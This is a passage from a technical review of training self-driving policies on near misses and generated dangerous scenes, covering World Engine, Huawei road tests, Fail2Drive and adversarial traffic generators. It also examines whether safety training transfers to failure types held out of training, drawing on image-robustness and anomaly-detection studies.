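| The same, with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 | 89.0 |

The full method raised the closed-loop score by 9.1 points. Reinforcement learning on recorded rare scenes added 1.8 points, letting the policy drive in rebuilt scenes added 4.5, and generated traffic added 2.8. About half of the gain therefore came from training the policy on the consequences of its own actions, which recordings cannot provide. The split might differ if the researchers had added the components in another order.

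Reinforcement learning did little by itself. Trained on the same recorded rare scenes, it scored less than a point higher than imitation, and its success rate was slightly lower. Training it on ordinary scenes lowered the success rate on rare ones. But no version in the table was trained to imitate good driving in the rebuilt scenes, so the experiment can't show whether the larger gains need reinforcement learning or only the new situations.

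Generated traffic raised the success rate by 10.9 percentage points but lowered progress by 9.1 points, which suggests that the policy avoided some collisions by driving more cautiously. The synthetic replays produced a success rate of 87.2%, close to the full method's, but by far the lowest progress. The test lasts only four seconds, so a car can pass it by braking early and barely moving.

Choosing a method by open-loop score would have led to the wrong choice. On rare scenes, the synthetic replays scored highest, at 62.7, compared with 59.8 for the full method. The check on ordinary scenes was also open-loop, so the nuPlan results are weaker evidence about over-caution in those scenes than closed-loop results would be.

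No comparison isolates the effect of near misses, because the filter keeps failures and near-failures together and the researchers did not train a version on failures alone. World Engine's results therefore support practising in difficult scenes and their variations, but do not test Michigan's main claim.

### How similar the tests were to the training

The researchers took the nuPlan test scenes from different recordings than the training scenes but chose them by much the same rule. They looked for short sequences in which baseline models were likely to fail, including near-collisions and departures from the road. The test also ran in World Engine's own simulator. A good result therefore shows that the policy can handle new examples of the dangers it was trained on, in the same kind of simulation. Testing the policy on an unfamiliar type of failure would require keeping all examples of that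 type out of training.

Selecting scenes that a baseline fails can also exaggerate an improvement. Some failures are partly bad luck, and a slightly different policy may pass those scenes without being better overall. This effect is unlikely to explain much here, because further training on recorded scenes left the success rate almost unchanged or lowered it. The full method's gain of 15.2 percentage points is about 44 of the 288 scenes, too many to attribute to chance in scene selection. Its lead of 1.7 points over the synthetic replays is only about five scenes.

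The researchers have published their code, including the training code, so others can check the nuPlan results. They could also change the selection rule or run the trained policy in another simulator, which would be more informative than repeating the original test.

### Comparing World Engine with more driving data

The researchers trained the base policy on only half of the available scenes so that they could compare World Engine with simply adding more data. They trained other policies by imitation on about 12,000 to 103,000 scenes. More data steadily improved ordinary driving, but the gains on rare scenes levelled off. World Engine, starting from 50,000 scenes, outperformed the policy trained on all 103,000.

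This result is useful because the method found its rare scenes within the original 50,000 and needed no further recordings. It did need 11 hours of reinforcement learning, plus computing time to rebuild and simulate the scenes. The original training took 179 hours on eight processors.

The larger claims are less certain. The paper's text estimates that matching the closed-loop gain would take about 10 times as much training data, but a figure caption puts it at about 14 times. Starting from 50,000 scenes, that is roughly 500,000 or 700,000 scenes, five to seven times the size of the largest set the researchers tried. The gap between the two estimates suggests how uncertain it is to extrapolate that far, especially from a curve that is already flattening.

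The comparison also assumes that a developer would add more driving of the usual kind. A company with a large fleet could instead search its recordings for rare scenes and add only those. In the nuPlan experiment, recorded rare scenes raised the closed-loop score only a little, but they came from drives the policy had already trained on. New recordings of rare events might help more.

### Simulated tests at Huawei

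The researchers next applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which runs on over a million vehicles. The base policy learned from about 80,000 hours of driving in over 100 cities. For the further training, they mixed one million generated clips with five million clips of common driving.

Huawei's quality assurance system ran the tests in closed-loop simulation on the computer used in its production cars. The scenarios lasted about 20 seconds, compared with four seconds in the nuPlan tests, which gave more of the consequences of a mistake time to appear.

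| Scenarios | Event | Reduction after World Engine training |
|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | Collisions with the car cutting in | 45.5% |
| 643 rare cut-ins | Time-to-collision events | 13.4% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collisions at intersections | 24.1% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| 10,986 common cases | Collisions with stationary objects | 20.0% |
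| 10,986 common cases | Collisions with moving objects | 13.2% |

The abstract gives no figure for the fall in simulated collisions. The introduction gives a reduction of "up to 45.5%", which is the result for cut-ins, the largest of the six results. The percentage is also hard to judge without the number of collisions. A fall from 11 to 6 or from 110 to 60 would be 45.5%, but the first could easily be chance.

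Time-to-collision events fell much less than cut-in collisions. If these events are cut-ins that came dangerously close, the policy may have turned some collisions into near misses without preventing many of the close approaches. That is still an improvement, but a near miss leaves little margin if the road is wet or the other driver does something unexpected.

The reduction may have been smaller for pedestrians and cyclists because the policy had less useful practice with them than with cars cutting in. The researchers acknowledge that their traffic model doesn't reproduce the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists as well as they would like.

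These results also provide some evidence about the seesaw. All six measures improved, so fixing rare failures did not obviously increase other failures. But the categories are broad, and a new kind of intersection crash could appear while the total for intersections falls. None of the six covers progress or unnecessary braking, so only collision counts support the claim that ordinary driving did not suffer.

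The improvement came from a single round of training. When the researchers trained the smaller nuPlan policy for several rounds, it tended to become unstable. They suspect that its 58.3 million parameters were too few to learn the new corrections without disrupting what it had already learned, a problem similar to Liu's seesaw. The instability matters because developers want to repeat the process whenever they find another failure. Nobody has yet shown whether a larger network would solve the problem.

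### Driving in Shanghai

The final test used a Huawei AITO M9 on public roads in Shanghai. The policy drove a 65-kilometre route of urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70-kilometre route through town and residential streets once at night. It completed the 200 kilometres without a disengagement, while the base policy needed one safety intervention.

That intervention followed a cut-in, in which a driver in the next lane began to merge, apparently unaware of the test car approaching from behind. The base policy failed to respond and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the policy trained with World Engine recognised the cut-in early and adjusted its speed smoothly.

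The training was meant to produce this behaviour, and seeing it outside the simulator is encouraging. But the two policies faced different drivers at different moments, and a difference of one intervention over 200 kilometres is too small to show which policy is safer. Researchers could compare them more closely by reconstructing the base policy's cut-in from the recording and running both policies in it.

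The exact encounters in the road test could not have been in the training data, so the paper calls it a genuine test of generalisation to unfamiliar situations. However, cut-ins were among the dangers that the researchers had deliberately trained for. The researchers also could not rule out that the training data included drives on the same Shanghai roads, because checking 80,000 hours of recordings for overlapping routes was impractical.

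## Testing on failure types left out of training

The policy that slowed for a merging car in Shanghai had been trained on cut-ins. Near misses would be far more useful if training on them also helped a policy handle dangers nobody had recorded. To find out whether it does, developers must test a policy on a failure type they left out of training entirely.

### Three degrees of novelty

A dangerous scenario can be new to a policy to three different degrees.

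| Degree of novelty | Training contains | The test contains |
|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known type | Cars cutting in 8 to 20 metres ahead on motorways | A car cutting in 12 metres ahead on a street in another city |
| New combination of known elements | Pedestrians crossing, and parked vans to steer around | A pedestrian crossing while the car steers around a van |
| New cause | Nothing falling from a vehicle | A lorry shedding its load |

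A policy can often handle a new instance by doing roughly what worked in similar examples. A new combination may need a response that no example contains. In the table's example, the car has to stop beside the van, perhaps in the oncoming lane, but in training it drove past every van. With a new cause, the policy must first recognise that something unfamiliar is dangerous.

Whether a failure counts as a held-out type depends on how developers define the types. For a policy trained on cut-ins, a lorry that brakes suddenly is a new instance of a familiar type if both count as "conflict with a vehicle ahead", but a held-out type if cut-ins and sudden braking count separately. Developers could choose whichever definitions make their policy look better, so they should write them down before training.

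### Leaving out one type at a time

A leave-one-type-out test trains a separate policy for each failure type, with that type missing:

1. Define each type by what starts the event, how it unfolds and what response would prevent the failure.
2. Remove one type from the driving logs, the near misses and the augmented data.
3. Choose all settings, such as the share of near misses in a batch, using only the remaining types.
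4. Train the policy, freeze it, and test it in closed loop on the missing type. Run the same scenes without the danger to check for needless braking.
5. Put the type back, remove the next one and start again.

Two other policies make the results easier to interpret, one trained without near misses and one trained on near misses of every type. If c is the collision rate on the held-out type, then

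share of the gain that transfers = (c_none − c_others) / (c_none − c_all),

where the labels show which near misses the policy trained on. The share is 100% if practice with other types helps as much as practice that includes the missing one, and negative if it does harm.

The figures below are invented to show how such results might look. They give collision rates in 1,000 closed-loop tests of each type.

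| Failure type (invented data) | No near misses | Near misses of the other three types | Near misses of all four types | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 20% | 12% | 6% | 57% |
| Sudden braking ahead | 16% | 8% | 5% | 73% |
| Pedestrian from behind a van | 30% | 24% | 9% | 29% |
| Fast car approaching from behind | 10% | 16% | 4% | −100% |
| Average | 19% | 15% | 6% | 31% |

The average collision rate falls from 19% to 15%, but collisions with a car approaching from behind rise by more than half. Training on the other three failure types mostly taught the policy to brake, which is the wrong response when the car behind cannot stop.

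The simple average also gives equal weight to all four types, as if they were equally common. If cars approaching from behind made up 70% of dangerous encounters and the other types 10% each, the overall collision rate would rise from 13.6% to 15.6%. Reporting only the simple average would make a more dangerous policy look safer.

Du (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, gives a real example of a similar trade-off. Du's policy often failed to speed up when another vehicle approached from behind, so Du retrained it on altered demonstrations in which the car did speed up. In 1,250 simulated critical scenarios, rear collisions fell from 7 to 5, but events that Du classed as aggressive driving, often because the car was very close to other vehicles, rose from 60 to 111.

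Du points out that the retrained policy had no front collisions in 1,250 runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.24%. Rear collisions fell by only 0.16 percentage points, so the test can't rule out an increase in front collisions large enough to cancel the benefit.

### How a held-out type leaks into training

Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, tested a policy on versions of a scene in which the other drivers behaved differently. They noted that a policy that copes with every version has either seen similar situations in training or generalises well. Testing on a failure type left out of training can separate these explanations only if no information about that type has reached the policy.

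Driving logs are the most obvious way for a held-out failure type to leak into training. Suppose the logs contain 2,000 cut-ins and a search meant to remove them finds 95%. The other 100 stay in the training data, labelled as ordinary driving. Developers may also reuse a base policy trained on the complete logs, because retraining it takes a lot of compute.

A scenario generator can introduce a held-out failure type into the training data even if developers never request it. RCG, for example, favours paths that resemble behaviour in real crash footage. If that footage includes cut-ins, a generator set to produce merging conflicts may still produce vehicles that move like a car cutting in. To hold cut-ins out fully, developers would have to remove them from the footage and retrain the network that compares behaviours.

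Failure types are harder to leave out when a model is pre-trained on text and images from the internet, which probably include descriptions and videos of most known crash types. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a driving benchmark with 17 new classes of scenario. It allows such models because tracing all their training data is impractical, but it forbids training on the benchmark's own scenarios. It also includes situations that are unlikely to appear in real driving data, such as a wall across the road with a picture of a road printed on it.

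Tuning on the held-out failure type can also exaggerate success. Suppose a developer tries ten settings that all have a true collision rate of 15%, and tests each in 1,000 runs. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 1.7 percentage points below the true rate by chance.

A benchmark stops being a held-out test once developers use it to improve their system. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined existing driving models with separately designed skills, such as passing an obstacle. Coding agents revised the skills after studying records of the system's driving, first on two versions of another benchmark and then on Fail2Drive. After the Fail2Drive revisions, the system succeeded on 89% to 96.5% of that benchmark's routes, depending on the driving model. Huang and colleagues kept some routes out of the revisions, but the agents could still learn about a type of danger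 from the other routes.

### New instances of a hidden pedestrian

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful test with new instances. Vision-language-action models take in images and text and output actions, in this case a path for the car. The researchers rebuilt recorded street scenes in simulation and added a parked vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it.

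The researchers used 100 scenes for training, 20 for choosing between versions of a model, and 20 sealed scenes for the final test. They paired each dangerous scenario with an otherwise identical one without the pedestrian. After each round of training, they generated more examples at the times to collision where the model still failed most often.

In the open-loop test, AutoVLA planned a collision-free path in 57.9% of critical moments after training, up from 26.1% before. ReCogDrive, the other vision-language-action model, improved from 39.0% to 76.5%. But in the closed-loop test, the same training raised AutoVLA's rate of pedestrian collisions from 35.6% to 74.9%. Two further rounds of training in closed loop reduced that rate to 12.3%, and ReCogDrive finished at 4.9%.

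The twin scenarios were essential because, without them, ReCogDrive learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there. When Luo and colleagues trained it without the twins, its collision-free rate reached 94.4%, compared with 75.1% for the equivalent model trained with them, but its progress score on roads without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224.

On a test track with a pedestrian dummy, the original ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five trials, the version trained only in open loop in four, and the version with further closed-loop training in two. The closed-loop version had performed best in simulation. Five trials are too few to rank the versions, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on one simulator.

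Luo and colleagues also trained the models to stop at stop signs, starting either from the original models or from those already trained on pedestrians. The scores before stop-sign training give a rough indication of transfer, because the pedestrian training had not taught the models to stop at signs.

| Model | Stops correctly: original model | After pedestrian training only | After stop-sign training only | Share transferred |
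|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10.0% | 21.5% | 89.7% | 14% |
| ReCogDrive | 0.0% | 0.3% | 66.7% | Under 1% |

AutoVLA's 14% may overstate how much pedestrian training helped. Its rate of unnecessary braking at stop signs that applied to another road also rose, from 6.4% to 10.7%, so some of the extra stops may have come from braking more often in general. Pedestrian training also included ordinary driving data, which could account for part of the improvement. Stopping at a sign is also a traffic rule, so it is less similar to avoiding a pedestrian than many collision types would be.

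Pedestrian training also seems to have made stop signs harder to learn. After four rounds of stop-sign training, the models trained on pedestrians first stopped correctly 59.9% and 35.8% of the time, compared with 89.7% and 66.7% for the models without pedestrian training. The pedestrian-trained models kept most of their pedestrian skill, which may have limited how much they could change.

### New combinations and causes in Fail2Drive

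Fail2Drive runs in CARLA and consists of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic conditions, but one adds something that standard CARLA training does not contain. *BLUE* (2026) gives the formula for the change in score:

relative change = 100 × (score on altered route − score on familiar route) / score on familiar route.

SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the altered ones, a relative drop of 30.6%. The average drop across seven models was 22.8%. The next table covers the four strongest models and uses a score that combines success with driving quality.

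| What the altered route tests | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something harmless | Roadworks in the opposite lane | −4.4% |
| Slowing for an unfamiliar danger | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | Roadworks without the usual warning sign | −33.6% |
| Behaviour rarely shown in training | A completely blocked road | −53.6% |

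These categories do not exactly match the three degrees of novelty, because a change that looks minor to a developer can be a new failure type for the policy. Roadworks without a warning sign are arguably a new instance, yet the score of TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, fell from 33 to zero when the sign was removed. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, but its score still fell from 100 to zero when the traffic cones were missing. Both models had apparently learned to react to particular objects instead of checking whether the road was clear.

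Pedestrians walking along the lane are a new combination of familiar elements, since the models had seen pedestrians and had learned to follow slow vehicles. SimLingo's score still fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. Its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there. The wall across the road comes closest to a new cause of failure, and all four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero.

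Part of these large falls comes from adding a danger to the route, whether or not that danger is new. For the wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route contains no danger, so a policy that handled only half of all familiar dangers would lose about half its successes even if the added danger were familiar. The comparison is fairer in the slowing category, where both routes contain a danger that needs a similar response. A better comparison for the blocked road would be a familiar hazard that also makes the car stop and wait.

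The altered routes are at least solvable. A rule-based driver that Gerstenecker and colleagues extended to cover the new scenarios succeeded on 95.3% of the routes, although it had access to information from the simulator that an ordinary car would not have.

Fail2Drive's results show how badly current models can fail outside their training data, but not whether training on near misses would help. Testing that would require training the same model with and without near misses of the familiar types, then comparing the two versions on the altered routes. The result might also apply only to CARLA. *LaWanle* (2026) leaves CARLA benchmarks out of its comparison because their game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes allow a policy to overfit to the simulator.

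Results from before ROSE-Drive's developers revised it on Fail2Drive offer some evidence of transfer. With the skills frozen, success rose from 64% to 82% with a driving model called AutoMoT, and from 67.2% to 80% with SimLingo. These figures average the familiar and altered routes, so the familiar ones could account for part of the gain. With SimLingo, however, success on the altered routes must have risen from 55% to at least 60%, because the average would otherwise fall short of 80% even if the system had succeeded on every familiar route.

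The driving models learned nothing new in this test. The skill for passing an obstacle calculates a path from the obstacle's size and the free space on the road, so it can treat a hay bale much like a parked car. The test is good evidence that a skill based on geometry can transfer, but weaker evidence that a policy will learn such a skill from near misses.

### Robots and unpractised disturbances

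*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tests driving models and also a warehouse robot in simulation. The researchers vary the gap the robot has to pass through and establish in advance whether each gap is passable. A detour through the next aisle is always available, so the test can score stopping, waiting and going around. A test that counted only arrivals would treat a correct stop at a blocked gap as a failure.

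This design could measure how well recovery training transfers. Developers could train a robot on passable gaps and a few kinds of blockage, then test it on a kind they left out. They could also move the edges of the gap a little at a time to find where the robot starts to misjudge it, which a single success rate can't show.

Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, distinguish unfamiliar states caused by the policy's own errors from those caused by outside disturbances or an inaccurate model of the robot. For example, a gust of wind can push a drone somewhere the expert never flew, even if the drone copies the expert perfectly.

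The method trains the policy to avoid errors that would grow, and adds a separate controller that counteracts disturbances without needing examples of them. Under the method's assumptions, the combination limits how far the robot can drift from its intended behaviour. This could help a drone cope with wind conditions absent from its training. It would not help if the intended path led into an obstacle, because the controller is designed to keep the drone close to that path.

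### Training with one generator and testing with another

A policy trained on generated attacks may learn patterns specific to that generator. Testing it on attacks from a different generator can reveal this. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces a training method, ADV-0, and uses this kind of test to compare it with other methods.

ADV-0 trains an attacker, which controls another vehicle, alongside the driving policy. For each scene, the attacker proposes several paths and estimates the reward J that the policy would earn against each one. It then chooses a path with probability proportional to

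e^(−J/τ).

If τ is 0.1 and two paths would give the policy rewards of 0.5 and 0.7, the attacker is about seven times as likely to choose the first, more harmful path. It also learns to propose harmful paths more often as the policy improves. Because the reward covers progress and staying on the road as well as collisions, an attack can succeed by making the car stall or leave its lane.

The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them in recorded traffic and against several generators. The table gives average crash rates. CAT is the generator described earlier. The researchers did not train any of the policies against SAGE.

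| Training traffic | Tested in recorded traffic | Tested against CAT | Tested against ADV-0 | Tested against SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 37.4% | 33.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 30.7% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 26.3% |

Compared with training on recorded traffic, ADV-0 reduced the crash rate by 8.5 percentage points against its own attacks and by 7.6 points against SAGE. Nearly 90% of the improvement carried over to a generator the policies had not been trained against. For CAT, the reductions were 5.5 and 3.2 points, so only about 60% carried over. Results typically varied by two to four points between training runs, which makes CAT's figure particularly uncertain.

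Further training with ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two existing planners, PlanTF from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both still did slightly worse than the reinforcement learning policies. The researchers suggest that covariate shift from behaviour cloning is one reason.

However, a new generator does not necessarily produce a new type of failure. These generators all create danger by changing how other traffic moves, and all ran in the same simulator. Success against SAGE is evidence that the policies did not simply memorise ADV-0's attacks, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a falling load or a pedestrian the sensors miss.

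The researchers also tested the policies on recorded scenes with very short times to collision, hard braking or unusual paths. When other traffic reacted to the car, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% with CAT and 90% with recorded traffic alone. This result is more relevant to real roads because no generator had altered the test scenes. But the near-miss rate excludes collisions, so a lower rate is an improvement only if collisions did not rise. The scenes were also chosen mostly for their severity, so the test did not hold out a particular cause.

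### How many studies went beyond new instances

Six projects trained or revised a driving system using dangerous events: World Engine, the Michigan study, ROSE-Drive, ADV-0, Du's thesis and the work of Luo and colleagues. Four designed their tests around new instances only. ROSE-Drive's testing on Fail2Drive went beyond new instances, and the Michigan announcements give too little detail about the testing to classify it. None of the six bases its main results on a full leave-one-type-out test.

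The four projects are evidence that training on known dangers can help a policy handle new examples of those dangers, at least in simulation. The projects' success rates are not reliable estimates of performance on failure types that developers have not thought of. The stop-sign scores in the study by Luo and colleagues suggest that transfer can be close to zero, though a single pair of tasks is too little evidence to tell how common that is.

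### The case for a general evasive skill

One reason a policy might handle failure types left out of training is that many failures develop in the same way, however they begin. If a car cuts in, a lorry brakes or a deer runs into the road, the gap ahead closes. The braking needed depends on the closing speed and the distance, not on what the obstacle is. A policy that had learned to respond to the gap would not need a near miss for every possible cause.

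Fail2Drive gives this argument some support. The four strongest models lost only 7.2% of their score when they had to slow for an unfamiliar danger. The frozen skills in ROSE-Drive also worked from positions, movement and free space, and they improved results before anyone adapted them to the benchmark.

A policy may fail in an unfamiliar situation even when the right action is the same as in training. In one scenario from the Fail2Drive benchmark, a vehicle crosses a junction when it should give way. In standard CARLA training, only emergency vehicles do this. When the benchmark used an ordinary car instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often, although the right response was still to yield. Similarly, two models were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

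Better sensors would not prevent all of these failures. PlanT 2.0 was given the exact position of every object, yet its score fell by 69.5% when obstacles blocked the whole road. It had not learned to use those positions to stop in that situation.

Similar collisions can also have different causes within the policy. *SPHINX* (2026) gives the example of two crashes, one because the policy recognised another road user too late and the other because it accelerated too confidently. Training the policy with near misses that improve early recognition may not reduce overconfident acceleration.

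The hidden-pedestrian experiment suggests that training may not even teach the shared part of the response. In open-loop tests, the two vision-language-action models learned mainly to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle. After the pedestrian appeared, one model braked harder in only 11.5% of cases and the other in only 18.5%. Slowing near parked vehicles is sensible, but it would not help when someone steps off a pavement with no parked vehicle nearby.

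A general braking skill therefore seems plausible, but the evidence for a general ability to avoid danger is much weaker. Some failures require the car to accelerate, as with the fast car approaching from behind, and others require it to steer or wait. Developers could test how far the skill extends by grouping failure types according to the response they need. Training with pedestrians but without animals would show whether braking transfers to a new cause. Leaving out every situation where the car must stop and wait would show whether a policy can find a response it has never practised, which the models in Fail2Drive often failed to do.

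## What other fields found about unseen failure types

Driving researchers have hardly ever left a whole failure type out of training, but researchers in other fields have done it for years. Leaving out one kind of image noise or one fault in a simulated chemical plant takes little effort, and nobody gets hurt when the system fails. Many early results were discouraging. Newer models have improved on some of them, most clearly in image recognition.

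### Training on every distortion but one

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, boat and chair. Networks trained on a single distortion recognised objects under that distortion better than people did. To a person, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better on uniform noise than the 6.25% accuracy expected from guessing.

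They also ran a leave-one-type-out test, training networks on every distortion except one. These networks did well on all eight distortions used in training but scored only about 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A specialist network trained on that noise scored over 70%. If a network without any noise training performs at chance, training on the other distortions gave at most about 12% of the gain from training on the noise itself.

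Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a better result and pointed out that the earlier study had used far stronger noise. They took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. On the three groups without noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. Noise training can therefore help a little with other corruptions, such as fog and blur.

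They then trained a second network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier, and trained the classifier on that noise. The amount of Gaussian noise needed to cause a mistake nearly doubled, from 74.8 to 136.7 on their scale, but accuracy on corruptions other than noise rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%. For driving, this suggests that a generator that keeps producing harder cut-ins could make a policy much better at handling cut-ins but hardly better at anything else.

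### Why some augmentation transfers

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that augmentation helps mainly when it resembles the corruption in the test. They measured resemblance as

distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

where a is one of many sampled augmentations, c is a sampled corruption, and f records how each changes a network's internal representation of an image. The minimum matters because only the closest augmentation counts. A broad mixture can therefore be close to many corruptions at once, even if most of it is irrelevant to any one of them.

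In one study, researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the training changes to the corruption was above 0.6. Some resemblances are easy to miss. Overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, so networks trained on shifted copies coped better with blur even though they had not been trained on blurred images. Training on merging manoeuvres can leak information about held-out cut-ins in the same way.

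Mintun and colleagues then built ten new corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about as hard for a network with standard training. The table shows by how many percentage points each augmentation method reduced that network's error.

| Augmentation method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
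| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

On the ten new corruptions, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost nearly all its advantage. The methods that apply a wider range of changes kept more than half of theirs, so some of the benefit does transfer to dissimilar corruptions. But the result depends heavily on which corruptions are tested. When two of the ten were left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were barely better than standard training.

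One of their smaller experiments is more encouraging for rare events. They trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A handful of near misses of a neglected type might likewise help more than thousands of extra cut-ins. But impulse noise works the same way in every image, whereas twenty near misses with cyclists could each involve a different situation.

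### What larger models changed

These experiments used networks trained on about a million photographs or fewer. Newer models are trained on images from across the web, including many that are blurry, noisy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on anything new. They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them.

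The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. In 2018, people had been well ahead. To find out how much room was left, Li and colleagues trained one large model directly on the new distortions:

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
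| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The average before direct training was 57%, far above the 6% expected from guessing. This changes the conclusion from 2018, because an unfamiliar distortion does not always reduce a good model to guessing. The comparison is loose, since the distortions and their strengths differ between the studies. Direct training still raised the average to 88%, so broad training had not replaced training on the specific distortion.

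Newer benchmarks don't always test for novelty. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on 49 kinds of image change, but many of these are familiar, such as blur and noise. High accuracy on clean images can't safely replace such tests. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

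In all these image tests, the right answer stays the same when the image changes. For example, a dog covered in stickers is still a dog. Driving is harder in this respect because a new danger on the road can change both what the car sees and what it should do.

### Finding defects nobody has labelled

Anomaly detection is closer to the near-miss problem because developers typically have many normal examples and very few failures. A detector trained only on normal examples flags whatever differs from them. A supervised detector also learns from known failures, but it may then detect only failures like those.

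In *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, Ding, Pang and Shen (2022) compared supervised detectors in two settings, using images of products, Martian terrain and the human body. In the hard setting, they gave the detectors ten examples of one type of anomaly and tested them on all the other types. In the general setting, the ten examples could come from any type.

Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal image. Random guessing scores 0.5. KDAD learned only from normal images, DevNet is an existing supervised detector, and DRA is the method Ding and colleagues introduced.

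| Dataset | DevNet, general setting | DevNet, unseen types | KDAD, unseen types | DRA, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.867 | 0.847 | 0.779 | 0.935 |
| Metal nuts | 0.991 | 0.965 | 0.734 | 0.945 |
| Fabric (AITEX) | 0.887 | 0.683 | 0.580 | 0.733 |
| Solar cells (ELPV) | 0.846 | 0.702 | 0.737 | 0.766 |
| Mars images (Mastcam) | 0.790 | 0.588 | 0.644 | 0.695 |
| Digestive tract (Hyper-Kvasir) | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.403 | 0.844 |

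DevNet's score fell by 0.14 to 0.20 on fabric, solar cells and Mars images when its examples came from a single type, but hardly fell on the other three datasets. These drops are approximate because the test images differ between the settings.

In Ding and colleagues' tests on unseen types, the supervised detector DevNet had a higher average score than KDAD on four of six datasets when trained with ten examples. That result doesn't support their conclusion that existing supervised detectors did worse than KDAD on most datasets. One of the four wins, on Hyper-Kvasir, means little because KDAD did worse than guessing there. With one training example, DevNet beat KDAD on three datasets. Known failures can therefore help a detector find unknown ones, but it is hard to tell in advance when they will.

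Transfer can work in one direction but not the other. DevNet scored 0.804 when trained on defects in polycrystalline solar cells and tested on defects in monocrystalline ones, while KDAD scored 0.679. With the two types swapped, DevNet scored 0.599 and KDAD scored 0.796, so testing only the first direction would have been misleading.

DRA combines four scores:

anomaly score = known + artificial + residual − normal.

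The "known" score measures resemblance to the labelled anomalies. The "artificial" score comes from training on made-up anomalies, such as a normal image with a patch of itself pasted in the wrong place. DRA computes the "residual" score by subtracting the average features of a few normal images and checking what remains for anything unusual. The "normal" score measures how ordinary the whole image looks. So an unfamiliar defect can raise the total score without resembling any labelled one. The artificial anomalies usually helped, but on Hyper-Kvasir they made DRA worse at detecting unseen types, perhaps because they were too unlike the real anomalies.

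More recent detectors still treat unseen anomalies as a separate problem. *IMPACT* (2026), which detects anomalies in sensor readings over time, trains an extra component on artificial examples of unseen anomalies. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares 3D scans of industrial parts with stored examples of both normal and anomalous ones. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) keeps the split between one known type and all the others, and varies how many test anomalies are of unknown types.

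*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) explains that this separation arises because a detector trained on one class of anomaly can recognise another only as a departure from normality. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) likewise argues that supervised detectors do well on recurring failures, while unsupervised detectors keep their advantage on unprecedented ones. It adds that failure archives over-represent severe and easily identified failures and often omit slow deterioration. Searches for near misses are similarly biased towards sudden braking.

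### Diagnosing faults from a description

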